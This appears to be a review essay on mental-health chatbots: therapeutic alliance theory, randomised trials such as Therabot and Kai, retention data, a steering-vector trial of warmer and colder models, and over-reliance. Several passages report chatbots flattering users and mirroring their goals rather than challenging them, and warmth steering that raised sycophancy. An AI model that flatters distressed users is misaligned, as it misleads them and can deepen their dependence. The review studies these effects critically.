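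The same team then ran a larger study of which impressions make up the relationship. *Affective and Goal-Oriented Factors of Relationship Formation in the Digital Therapeutic Alliance* (2026) studied 56 people who used Wysa and another CBT chatbot, Youper, over four weeks, according to a review on the CHI 2026 map, a website about papers from a major conference on human-computer interaction. The researchers grouped questions whose answers rose and fell together and found two main factors, affective (emotional) support and goal-oriented (practical) assistance. This is close to Bordin's scheme with goals and tasks merged. Having control over the conversation also contributed to the relationship.

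Trust did not predict the relationship on its own. It was associated with support and useful help, which the researchers interpret as its causes. This differs from the common view that people must trust an agent before they can form a relationship with it. If the researchers are right, designers should build trust by making replies supportive and useful.

The statistics don't show whether trust comes before the relationship or results from it. If trusting people rate the same reply as more supportive than wary people do, trust would be a cause, but it would still add nothing to the prediction once the model included the ratings of support, which is what the researchers found. Separating the two explanations would require randomly varying the quality of support and measuring whether trust changes afterwards. The two chatbots were also very similar (both were informal, accepted free text and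 had no memory), and the questionnaire was a first attempt. On this evidence, trust is plausibly a result of the relationship, at least in part, but the question is still open.

### Does it take two?

The best case for calling these relationships alliances is practical. Users report them without believing that the software is a person, and their reports seem to correlate with their behavior. *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 studies of AI and data-driven treatments, 12 of them about chatbots. It cites research in which scores on a six-statement digital version of the inventory predicted both how much people used an app and reductions in distress. In another study it cites, people reported a much stronger alliance with a chatbot than with a self-help book (an effect size of 0.83), so they do not rate every source of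 advice equally highly.

Malouin-Lachance and colleagues built a definition of the digital therapeutic alliance from these studies. It keeps Bordin's goals, tasks and bond, and adds user engagement and whatever helps or hinders the treatment. The definition is useful as a list of things to study, but it has two weaknesses. If engagement is part of the alliance, the finding that a strong alliance predicts engagement is partly true by definition. Malouin-Lachance and colleagues also count some studies as examples of goal alignment because the chatbot set the goals at the start. That makes the goals clear, but a user who goes along with them has not necessarily agreed to them. Researchers could address both problems by leaving engagement out of the definition and checking whether users had any say in the goals.

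*From Alliance to Nexus* (Brünahl et al., 2026) raises a more basic objection. Good therapy includes ruptures, temporary breakdowns in the alliance that can happen when, for instance, a therapist challenges a belief and the client takes offence. Repairing a rupture can strengthen the alliance and give the client new insight. Current chatbots tend to flatter and avoid confrontation, so they offer warmth without the challenges that help people change. Apparent agreement on goals is then only "goal mirroring", because the agent would have accepted any goal.

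Brünahl proposes calling the relationship a "digital therapeutic nexus" instead and sorting interactions into three levels. The replies in this table apply the scheme to the woman with the silent friend.

| Level | What the agent does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Gives facts or instructions and doesn't engage with feelings. | "People often fail to reply because of work, illness or a disagreement." |
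| Supportive | Validates feelings and asks questions, but avoids confrontation. | "That must hurt so much. You deserve friends who write back." |
| Transformational | Draws on the person's history, challenges them when appropriate, and notices and repairs ruptures. | "In March you were sure your sister hated you, and she had lost her phone. What's different this time?" |

The last reply is risky because the woman might answer, "So you think I'm making it up." To repair this rupture, the agent would have to admit that it had brought up her sister too soon, ask what she had heard in the question, and still return to the evidence when she was ready. An agent designed only to please would apologise and agree that the friend is cruel. Some Wysa users gave their agent similar chances to repair a rupture, with remarks such as "I don't think you understand what I'm saying".

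Brünahl argues that current systems reach only the informational and supportive levels, and that researchers should not use alliance scales below the transformational level. Brünahl's account of flattery is convincing, but the rule is too strict. It would stop researchers from finding out whether scores at the supportive level predict anything, which is the point in dispute. The transformational level also requires an agent that can deliver the full range of treatment without a clinician's supervision, although clients can form alliances with supervised trainees. Nor does agreement always require earlier disagreement, since a man who wants to sleep better and a therapist who offers to treat his insomnia can agree within a minute.

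Brünahl's view that only current limitations keep agents from the highest level may also be too generous, because an alliance involves commitment. A therapist who agrees to a goal can remember it, feel bound by it and answer to a professional body. An agent can store the goal and bring it up every week, which gives the user some of the benefit. But the company can shut the agent down without the user's agreement. When Woebot's maker retired the app, users who were still working towards a goal could no longer do so with the agent.

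In studies of human therapy, researchers can ask both the client and the therapist about the alliance, or have an observer rate it. Studies of agents have mostly relied on users' reports alone. Researchers can't rely on an agent's own report of how much it respects the user, but observers could read the transcripts and check whether the agent and user agreed on a goal, whether the agent kept to it the following week, and whether it maintained its position when the user objected for no good reason. Even if it felt nothing, an agent that passed these checks would be doing much of what Bordin described.

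So far, many users report a bond with an agent, sometimes within days, and some also report agreement on goals and tasks. "Digital therapeutic alliance" is an acceptable name for what they report, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the agent has agreed to anything. *Relationship-Centered Care* (Shukla, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should not try to maximise the bond, because it may replace the human relationships that people need for lasting recovery.

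A bond may still be useful if it helps people tolerate being challenged. Brünahl asks whether users would accept a challenge from an agent or leave. Users surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues rated respectful pushback above warmth, but it is easier to want pushback in general than to welcome it while upset. An offended user can close the app and never return, whereas an offended therapy client usually has another appointment the next week, when a good therapist will talk with them about what went wrong.

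## Do these agents relieve symptoms, and does the alliance explain it?

On average, agents seem to slightly relieve symptoms of depression over a few weeks or months. The evidence that they relieve anxiety is weaker. In some studies, users who think better of their relationship with the agent also improve more. This doesn't show that the relationship helps them, because people may warm to an agent that seems to be working.

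How strongly a trial shows that an agent relieves symptoms depends on the comparison group. People on a waiting list get nothing, so an agent may do better than a waiting list because it gives people attention, hope or something to do. A self-help book is a harder test, and a different chatbot is harder still. The 2017 Woebot trial, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, gave 70 students either Woebot or an e-book. Hawke and colleagues put Woebot's advantage for depression at an effect size of 0.44, but this was after only two weeks.

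### What the pooled trials show

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI agents. The agents reduced depression with an effect size of 0.21, or about one point on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5. A more cautious statistical method gave a plausible range from a benefit of 0.46 to a harm of 0.04, so the true effect could be zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and not statistically significant.

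The trials were mostly weak. The researchers judged 14 of the 20 to be at high risk of bias and two at low risk, and few trials followed people for more than three months. Generative agents showed more empathy than rule-based ones, but users did not report a stronger alliance with them than with other conversational programs.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials of these chatbots and found an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies, but almost no effect on anxiety (0.03 across eight studies with 1,161 participants). The depression results varied a lot between studies, so neither average is a good guide to what a particular agent will do.

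### Therabot and its waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College developed and tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that uses generative AI. Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list, and published the results in *NEJM AI*. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the study as the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot.

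Among people with depression, PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group after four weeks. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. These are large differences for any treatment. But the widely quoted 51% reduction in depression symptoms is the change in the Therabot group alone, and the waiting-list group improved by about half as much.

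John Torous, a psychiatrist quoted in The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), pointed out that with this design nobody can tell whether ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, would have produced similar effects. The trial also can't show how much Therabot's manner contributed, because users received it together with therapeutic techniques and somewhere to turn at night.

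Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 28 times: 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four of the 106 Therabot users, although some users may have needed several. The trial therefore tested a closely supervised agent. According to The Star, more than 100 people had also spent three years preparing example scenarios and responses for Therabot, so the results may not apply to a general-purpose chatbot with a sympathetic system prompt.

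### Two trials that found no benefit

*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a much longer American trial of 400 people from racial or ethnic minority groups who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to a generative AI chatbot for maternal health, and the other half received a children's book every month. After a year, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7 and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9, but neither difference was significant.

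Because the trial was fairly large, its 95% confidence intervals make it unlikely that the chatbot reduced average anxiety by more than about 0.8 points or depression by more than about one point. However, it was a health chatbot rather than a therapy agent, and participants did not have to be distressed to join, so many may have had few symptoms to relieve. The result does show that giving people a helpful chatbot is not enough to improve their mental health on average.

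*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports an NHS trial of Wysa among patients waiting for talking therapy. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. This result is not very informative, because the researchers randomised only 76 people and lost touch with 30 of them. They had invited 625 patients, most of whom did not take part even though the app was free.

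### What Kai's therapy group shows

The trial of Kai is the largest described here and the only one that compared a language-model agent with face-to-face therapy. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with Kai, 12 weeks of group therapy or a waiting list. Kai chats with users in WhatsApp or iMessage, remembers earlier conversations, checks in every morning and evening, and offers exercises from CBT and other therapies.

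After 12 weeks, the Kai group's anxiety had improved by 2.17 points more on the GAD-7 than the therapy group's, and by 2.15 points more than the waiting list's. Therapy therefore did no better than the waiting list in this trial, so Kai's lead over therapy is weak evidence that it outperforms human therapists.

The average scores confirm this. They come from a second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (2026), by largely the same researchers. It reports 977 students instead of 995, but the design, the dates and the differences between groups match so closely that both papers almost certainly describe the same trial.

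| Measure and group | Start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7), Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Anxiety, group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Anxiety, waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |
| Depression (PHQ-9), Kai | 7.64 | 6.72 | 6.52 |
| Depression, group therapy | 8.15 | 7.88 | 8.04 |
| Depression, waiting list | 7.91 | 8.90 | 8.75 |

Anxiety fell by 0.9 points among Kai's users and rose by 1.2 points in both other groups. More than half of Kai's lead therefore comes from the other students getting worse. A trial can show that a new treatment beats an old one only if the old one worked in that trial. This course of therapy did not help these students' anxiety, so the trial provides very little evidence about how Kai would compare with effective therapy.

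Group therapy did help with depression, leaving participants 1.25 points better off than the waiting list after adjusting for where each group started. Kai's lead over therapy was only 0.65 points, which did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. So on the one symptom measure where group therapy worked, its results were roughly similar to Kai's.

Students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 therapy sessions, so poor attendance does not explain the result for anxiety, but group size might. Each 90-minute session had about 20 students and one psychologist, which leaves four and a half minutes per student if the students share the time equally. Kai's users spent about 82 minutes a week in a conversation entirely about them.

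Judging by the study's dates, most students probably completed the 12-week questionnaires around July 2025, shortly after a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. Anat Shoshani told Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, that national stress had probably influenced the outcomes. Because students were assigned at random, stress alone cannot explain why Kai's users did better than the waiting list. Kai may have kept students' anxiety from rising during a frightening few months, which would be a real benefit, but not the same as curing an anxiety disorder.

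The gain was modest for the average student. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) that it was unclear whether students felt less depressed or anxious. The results look better for students who started with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more. By the end, 57% of those in the Kai group had dropped below 10, compared with 10% in the therapy group and 7% on the waiting list. A one-point drop can be enough to cross that threshold, but this was true in all three groups, and few students in the other two crossed it.

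There are also reasons to wait for a second trial before relying on these numbers. Students knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so those who got the new technology may have given more hopeful answers than those who got nothing. Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. The second paper describes the trial as pre-registered, but gives a registration date about a month after data collection began. Kai's advantage over the waiting list on anxiety had an effect size of about 0.4, well above the pooled estimates for other agents. Kai may be better than those agents, but unusually favourable results from a company's own staff are also the most likely to shrink when someone else repeats the study.

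Shoshani does not claim that Kai is better than therapy. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, she said she would interpret the comparison "cautiously" and suggested that weekly group therapy may not have been enough for some students under prolonged stress.

Licensed clinicians also supported Kai, reviewing in real time the conversations that software had flagged for signs of acute distress and contacting students when needed. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports no serious adverse events. That is a good safety record for Kai with clinicians on call, but it does not show that the software would be as safe without them.

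### Does a stronger alliance with Kai reduce symptoms?

Shoshani and colleagues also tried to explain why Kai worked. They asked users to rate it on 15 statements adapted from a questionnaire about counsellors, and called the result the digital therapeutic alliance. They then fitted a mediation model in which a stronger alliance leads students to use Kai more, and using it more reduces their symptoms.

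ReachMD gives the coefficients, which are in standard deviations. The path from alliance to engagement was 0.31, so a student whose alliance rating was one standard deviation above another's would use Kai 0.31 standard deviations more. The path from engagement to symptoms was −0.58, so one standard deviation more use went with symptoms 0.58 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect of alliance:

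0.31 × −0.58 = −0.18

According to the model, a student whose alliance rating was one standard deviation higher would finish with symptoms 0.18 standard deviations lower, because of greater use. The standard deviation of students' final GAD-7 scores was about 4.4 points, so the difference would be about 0.8 points if anxiety were the only symptom in the model.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that the alliance caused anything. Students were randomly assigned to Kai, but how warm they found it and how many messages they sent were not randomized, so students who differed in these ways may have differed in others too.

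Improvement could also lead to the alliance and engagement, rather than result from them. Suppose a student tries a breathing exercise in the first week and sleeps better. She may well then rate Kai more highly and keep using it. In that case, her improvement came first. The researchers chose the direction of the arrows in their model, and a simple model with both arrows reversed can fit the same correlations equally well.

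A third factor could also produce all the links. Suppose some students are keener than others to get better, and that keenness correlates at 0.39 with the alliance rating, 0.8 with engagement and −0.73 with symptoms at the end. Alliance and engagement would then correlate at 0.39 × 0.8 = 0.31, and engagement and symptoms at 0.8 × −0.73 = −0.58. These are the correlations from the Kai trial, yet in this example neither the alliance nor the use of Kai affects anybody's symptoms. A single factor this strong is unlikely, but several weaker ones together are quite plausible, and they could account for part of the result even if the alliance accounts for the rest.

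Loneliness may be one of these factors. Shoshani and colleagues found that the loneliest students wrote about twice as many words to Kai each week as the least lonely (2,490 against 1,217). Compared with the waiting list, Kai also reduced anxiety by 2.9 points among lonely students and 1.1 points among students who were not lonely. If lonely people also tend to rate an agent as warmer, as lonely users of the chatbot Clare did, loneliness would contribute to a correlation between alliance, engagement and improvement even if the alliance itself had no effect.

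The results for post-traumatic stress give a direct reason to doubt that engagement with Kai caused improvement. Post-traumatic stress symptoms fell by about the same amount in all three groups, so on average Kai had no detectable effect on them. Yet among Kai's users, those who sent more messages had a greater reduction (a coefficient of −0.17). Unless Kai helped heavy users and harmed light ones, this difference must come from the kind of people who send many messages, or from people writing more as they recover. The same could be true of at least part of the link between engagement and improvement in anxiety and depression.

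In other studies, heavier use goes with worse symptoms. In the perinatal trial's chatbot group, people who used the chatbot more were more anxious, though they also slept longer. *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* found that people who used an agent briefly but steadily had more symptoms of depression and anxiety than those who had long conversations on fewer days. This may be because anxious people turn to an agent more often. Even so, researchers cannot assume that more engagement produces more recovery.

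Kai's success is also hard to attribute to the alliance because, Dolan reports, students rated Kai about as warm and professional as students in group therapy rated their human therapists. If the alliance was similar in both groups, it can't be why anxiety fell with Kai and rose in group therapy. Something else about Kai must have made the difference, such as its constant availability, the individual attention or the daily exercises.

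The rating scale also covered only part of what psychotherapists mean by an alliance. Its statements were about warmth, empathy and professionalism, so a student could give Kai full marks without having agreed with it on what to work on or how, which are two of the three features in Bordin's account. The ratings therefore come closer to measuring the success of Kai's persona than its collaboration with the student.

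### Which parts of the alliance went with improvement

CanRelax is an app for people with cancer that teaches relaxation and mindfulness. Its rule-based agent, Lumy, coaches users once a week, praises their progress and helps them when they get stuck. Every two weeks, users decide how many exercises to do. In an earlier analysis, the app reduced distress more than a waiting list did.

In *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) measured all three of Bordin's features of the alliance in week 4 and compared them with users' distress in week 10. They measured distress by combining the GAD-7 with the PHQ-9, leaving out the PHQ-9's question on suicidal thoughts. They adjusted for initial distress, sex, age and how much users had expected the app to help.

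| Feature of the alliance | Average rating (1 to 5) | Correlation with distress in week 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 2.79 | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Goal | 3.46 | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Bond | 4.04 | −0.10 | −0.27 to 0.09 |

Users who agreed with the app about goals and tasks tended to be less distressed six weeks later. Users rated the bond highest, but its link with distress was weaker and could easily be due to chance. If this pattern is right, Lumy's designers succeeded in making people feel cared for, but agreement on goals and tasks was more closely linked to getting better.

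The difference between −0.20 and −0.10 is small, however, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Many users rated the bond close to the maximum, which left little variation to correlate with anything. The analysis covered 117 people and excluded 160 others who did not provide enough follow-up data. Schläpfer and colleagues point out that other studies of digital treatments have also found stronger links for tasks and goals than for the bond, which makes the pattern more credible than this study alone would.

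CanRelax is somewhat better evidence about cause and effect than the Kai model, because the researchers measured the alliance six weeks before the outcome. But they adjusted only for distress at the start, not for any improvement during the first four weeks. A user who already felt calmer in week 4 could have rated Lumy more highly for that reason and still felt calmer in week 10. Schläpfer and colleagues suggest that a strong bond may result from early improvement rather than cause later improvement. People who expected more from the app at the start also reported a stronger alliance, so hope may have raised both the alliance and the improvement.

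Even if the link between alliance and distress were entirely causal, it would be small. The correlation for the complete alliance was −0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in distress that the other factors left unexplained (the paper's figure is about 5%). Making an agent somewhat easier to bond with would then change the average user's symptoms very little.

### A trial that would isolate the persona

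To find out what an accepting manner contributes, researchers would have to vary it at random and keep everything else the same. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a trial that separated parts of a treatment in this way. It enrolled 263 adults with social anxiety, most of whom took a nine-week online CBT course. In four of the six groups, participants received weekly written feedback on their homework from either an AI or a therapist. The researchers told half of these participants the truth about who wrote the feedback and deliberately misled the rest.

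About three in four participants had expected better results from a human. Yet neither the feedback's real author nor its supposed one made a measurable difference to symptoms or to how strong people felt the relationship was. Scores on a social anxiety questionnaire fell from about 40 to 28 with AI feedback and to 26 with a therapist's. Some people who had unknowingly received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well. Each of the six groups had only about 44 people, so the trial could have missed a modest difference. A psychologist also checked the AI's feedback before it went out, and the trial tested comments on homework rather than open conversation.

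To test the persona's effect, researchers could build four versions of one agent. Two would have a warm, accepting manner and two a polite but plain one. Within each pair, one version would agree goals and tasks with the user, while the other would assign a standard programme. All four would use the same language model, exercises, memory, reminders and safety checks, and write replies of about the same length. The plain versions would have to be as willing to talk about depression as the warm ones. In the trial by Sahab and colleagues, plain GPT-4 may have been less willing. Researchers could avoid deception by telling participants that they would get one of several versions. A fifth group, given a good self-help book, would show whether any version was worth using.

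The researchers would ask about symptoms and all three features of the alliance every week to see which changed first. If the warm manner strengthened the bond but did not relieve symptoms any further, they could conclude that a stronger bond of this kind does not help people get better. If it did relieve symptoms further, warmth would be a proven cause, but the alliance would be only a probable explanation, because warmth might also work by making the exercises more pleasant or raising people's expectations of them.

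The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. If whole agents reduce depression by an effect size of only 0.2 or so, their manner alone might contribute 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, a trial needs about 1,570 people using an agent with a warm manner and as many using one with a plain manner. The same 3,140 people could also be used to test the effect of agreeing goals with the agent, since half of each group would do so. That is more than three times as many people as in the Kai trial, but the response to Woebot's user survey suggests that the maker of a popular app could recruit them.

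## Does a warm persona keep people using an agent, and when does use become over-reliance?

An agent can do little for people who have stopped using it, and most people stop using mental health apps within days. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, a 2019 analysis, had retention data for 59 apps. For the median app, 69% of people who opened it on the first day opened it again the next day, 3.9% on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30.

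### Retention in trials and in ordinary use

Figures from studies are much higher. *We Have Spent Time, Money, and Effort*, a 2024 review, cites retention of 40% to 100% in studies of self-help programmes for mental health. In trials of chatbots that offer cognitive behavioural therapy, completion generally ranged from about 50% to 85%, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a 2025 review. For Woebot, completion was 74% in a trial for new mothers and about 50% in one for people with substance use problems.

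People in trials have volunteered, and researchers often remind or pay them. Day-30 app use and trial retention also measure different things. Someone who uses an app every other day has an even chance of opening it on day 30, but most trials would count them as retained.

Some agents have retained users better than the typical app. *Acceptability and Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Therapy for Anxiety and Depression (Youper)* reported in 2021 that 43% of 4,517 Youper users were still using the app in the fourth week. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) found that 69% of 5,082 paying American users of Mental, an app aimed mainly at men, came back after their first session.

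McAlister and colleagues also report a return rate of 92.6%, which is the share of sessions followed by another, not the share of people who came back. If nine people try an app once and a tenth uses it 100 times, the return rate is 91% (99 of 109 sessions), even though nine of the ten people never came back. Mental's users averaged 11.8 sessions with a standard deviation of 42.5, so a few very heavy users probably account for many of the sessions. The analysis also left out the 65% of American users who had not paid and so had less reason to return.

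None of these figures show what a persona contributes. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) comes closer, because it randomly assigned people to learn mindfulness skills from a web page, a chatbot or a generative agent. People practised on an average of 12.6 out of 30 days with the web page, 11.7 with the chatbot and 14.4 with the generative agent. Each group had only 13 to 15 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance and are not evidence that adding a conversation is enough to keep people practising.

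### What a high figure can mean

Suppose 40% of an agent's users are still active after a month. They may return because it helps, out of habit, or because they feel unable to cope without it. Someone who asks every hour whether a mole is cancerous also counts as active. Some of the 60% who left may have done so because they felt better.

People who use an agent more tend to report better outcomes in studies by its makers. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 new users of the support agent Ash. The median user was active on 19 of the first 28 days, but this is not a retention figure because the study only included people who answered a survey in week 4. Using Ash on ten more days was associated with a life satisfaction score about 0.27 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, after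 adjusting for the starting score. The number of messages people sent did not predict any measure of daily functioning.

In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that greater engagement was associated with better outcomes among 299 adults with depression or anxiety. Neither study had a control group and, as with Kai, people may have used the agent more because they were already improving.

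Researchers could distinguish benefit, habit and dependence by taking an agent away from a random half of its regular users for two weeks. If the agent had been helping, those users' symptoms should get worse compared with the other half's. If using it was only a habit, they would hardly notice. If they depended on it without benefiting, they would miss it badly at first but otherwise be no worse off. None of the studies described here did this.

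### A four-week trial of warmer and colder models

Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on how people respond to a warm manner over time. They made Llama-3.1-70B, a language model anyone can download and modify, warmer or colder by changing its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text.

They first had language models write thousands of example conversations with two alternative replies. The relationship-seeking reply might joke, express feelings, claim life experiences or show a personal interest in the user, while the relationship-avoiding reply was impersonal. The researchers then trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to the activations at one layer of the model. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. If *a* stands for the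 normal activations and *v* for the vector, the altered model works with

*a* + λ*v*

where λ sets the strength. The trial used five values of λ, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). At 0 the model behaved normally.

A system prompt can also set a model's tone, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the prompted models' relationship-seeking scores moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's moved by less than 0.25. The vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, so the trial cannot separate the appeal of warmth from that of flattery.

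The 2,028 British adults in the trial talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomized whether participants discussed emotional and personal topics or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second study, 1,506 people from the same pool had one session and answered questions a month later. Participants were randomly assigned within each study but not between the two, so comparing one session with a month of sessions gives weaker evidence.

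The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, averaged over the trial where the researchers asked more than once.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4. |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The gap did not change significantly. |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Ratings fell for all versions, and faster for warmer ones. |
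| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Ratings rose for all versions, and faster for warmer ones. |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | The gap did not change significantly. |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after the trial. |

Moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) appealed to people most and created the strongest attachment. The warmest version put some people off, perhaps because its displays of emotion and claims of experience seemed excessive for a machine. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on the same scale, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023.

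The engagement gap shrank because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people growing to like the colder models. Companies that train models on preferences collected in single conversations will overestimate how much users will enjoy warmth a month later, because its advantage is greatest at first.

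The trial does not show that warmth keeps people using an agent. Dropout did not differ between the versions, but participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, so they had reason to return even if the model bored them. A warm manner might well bring more unpaid users back in the first week, though the shrinking gap suggests this advantage would fade.

Warmth did not improve lasting wellbeing either. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 standard deviations (95% CI −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a tiny effect. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm version, but this benefit declined over the month. The participants were ordinary adults talking to a general-purpose model, so the result does not contradict trials in which distressed people improved with a therapy agent. It does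 suggest that warmth alone probably did not produce those improvements.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker may get little pleasure from the tenth cigarette of the day and still crave the eleventh.

Kirk and colleagues found signs of such a separation in their trial. Over the month, people enjoyed the warm versions less and felt less understood by them, but became sadder when the week's conversations ended. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who used cold versions. A single session with a warm version had no significant effect on that intention a month later.

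The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44% of participants did it. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to the AI only once. However, the goodbye rate did not differ significantly overall between the warm and cold versions, and some people may say goodbye to software out of politeness.

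For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependency is forming. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. If those people also discussed emotional topics instead of policy, the estimate was one more for every 11.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The researchers looked only at the direction of each person's trends, so a slight drop in enjoyment and a slight rise in sadness were enough to count. They measured wanting with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement with it rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad that something is ending without depending on it. Because warmth was randomly assigned, the trial shows that it made the pattern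 more common, but the trial did not test whether these people would have had trouble stopping.

### Personal conversations and the preference for people

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's warmth did. Discussing emotional topics instead of policy raised reliance by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 points for using a warm version of the model instead of a cold one. Reliance here meant wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, using its information or acting on its advice. Designers should therefore expect people to rely on a support agent even if its tone is neutral.

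A trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also varied the topic. Participants used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic, and to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. According to the summary of the original report in *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), both topic and mode influenced emotional dependence. People who trusted the chatbot from the start or felt socially drawn to it tended to become more dependent.

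Shi and colleagues later used data from 981 of the participants to study whether people would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, a human or both. Unlike in the team's experiments with strangers, "human" could mean a friend, a relative or a therapist.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
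| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Personal conversations significantly increased the preference for AI and reduced the preference for humans, compared with non-personal ones. Free choice of topic also increased the preference for AI but had no significant effect on the preference for humans. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, these differences are evidence that personal conversations caused the shift. However, nearly three-quarters of the personal group would still have chosen a human, and the researchers did not measure whether participants actually confided in people less.

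Only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial also remained in the analysis, partly because the researchers excluded those who missed daily tasks or sent few messages. Among those who remained, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen an AI at the start. Chance would rarely produce such a wide gap between groups of roughly 330 people, so the loss of participants may have made the groups differ in other ways too. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the initial preference but could not adjust for differences they had not measured.

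The analysis of the conversations is only correlational. Users whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end, with about twice the odds for each standard deviation of extra validation. More frequent empathetic replies were associated with 45% lower odds of choosing a human. These results don't establish that empathy draws people away from each other, because ChatGPT gives more validation to people who talk more about their feelings, and those people may have been growing fonder of AI for other reasons. To test whether empathy has this effect, researchers would have to vary the validation at random while keeping the topic the same.

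### When reliance becomes over-reliance

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for support and for help managing emotions. They do not consider this a problem in itself, however attached the person is. They call it over-reliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy.

| | Reliance | Over-reliance |
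|---|---|---|
| Control | She talks to the agent most evenings but can easily skip one. | She has tried to cut down, but keeps going back even though she is losing sleep. |
| Other people | She tells the agent what happened, and later tells her sister. | She no longer tells her sister, because only the agent understands. |
| Judgment | She asks what the agent thinks and then makes up her own mind. | She can't decide whether she has a right to be hurt until the agent tells her. |
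| Loss | She is annoyed when the app is down. | She panics when an update changes the agent's tone. |

Nguyen and colleagues list 14 signs of possible over-reliance and 35 kinds of harm. They looked for both in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, leaving out role-play. At least one sign appeared in 63% of the conversations and at least one harm in 10.5%.

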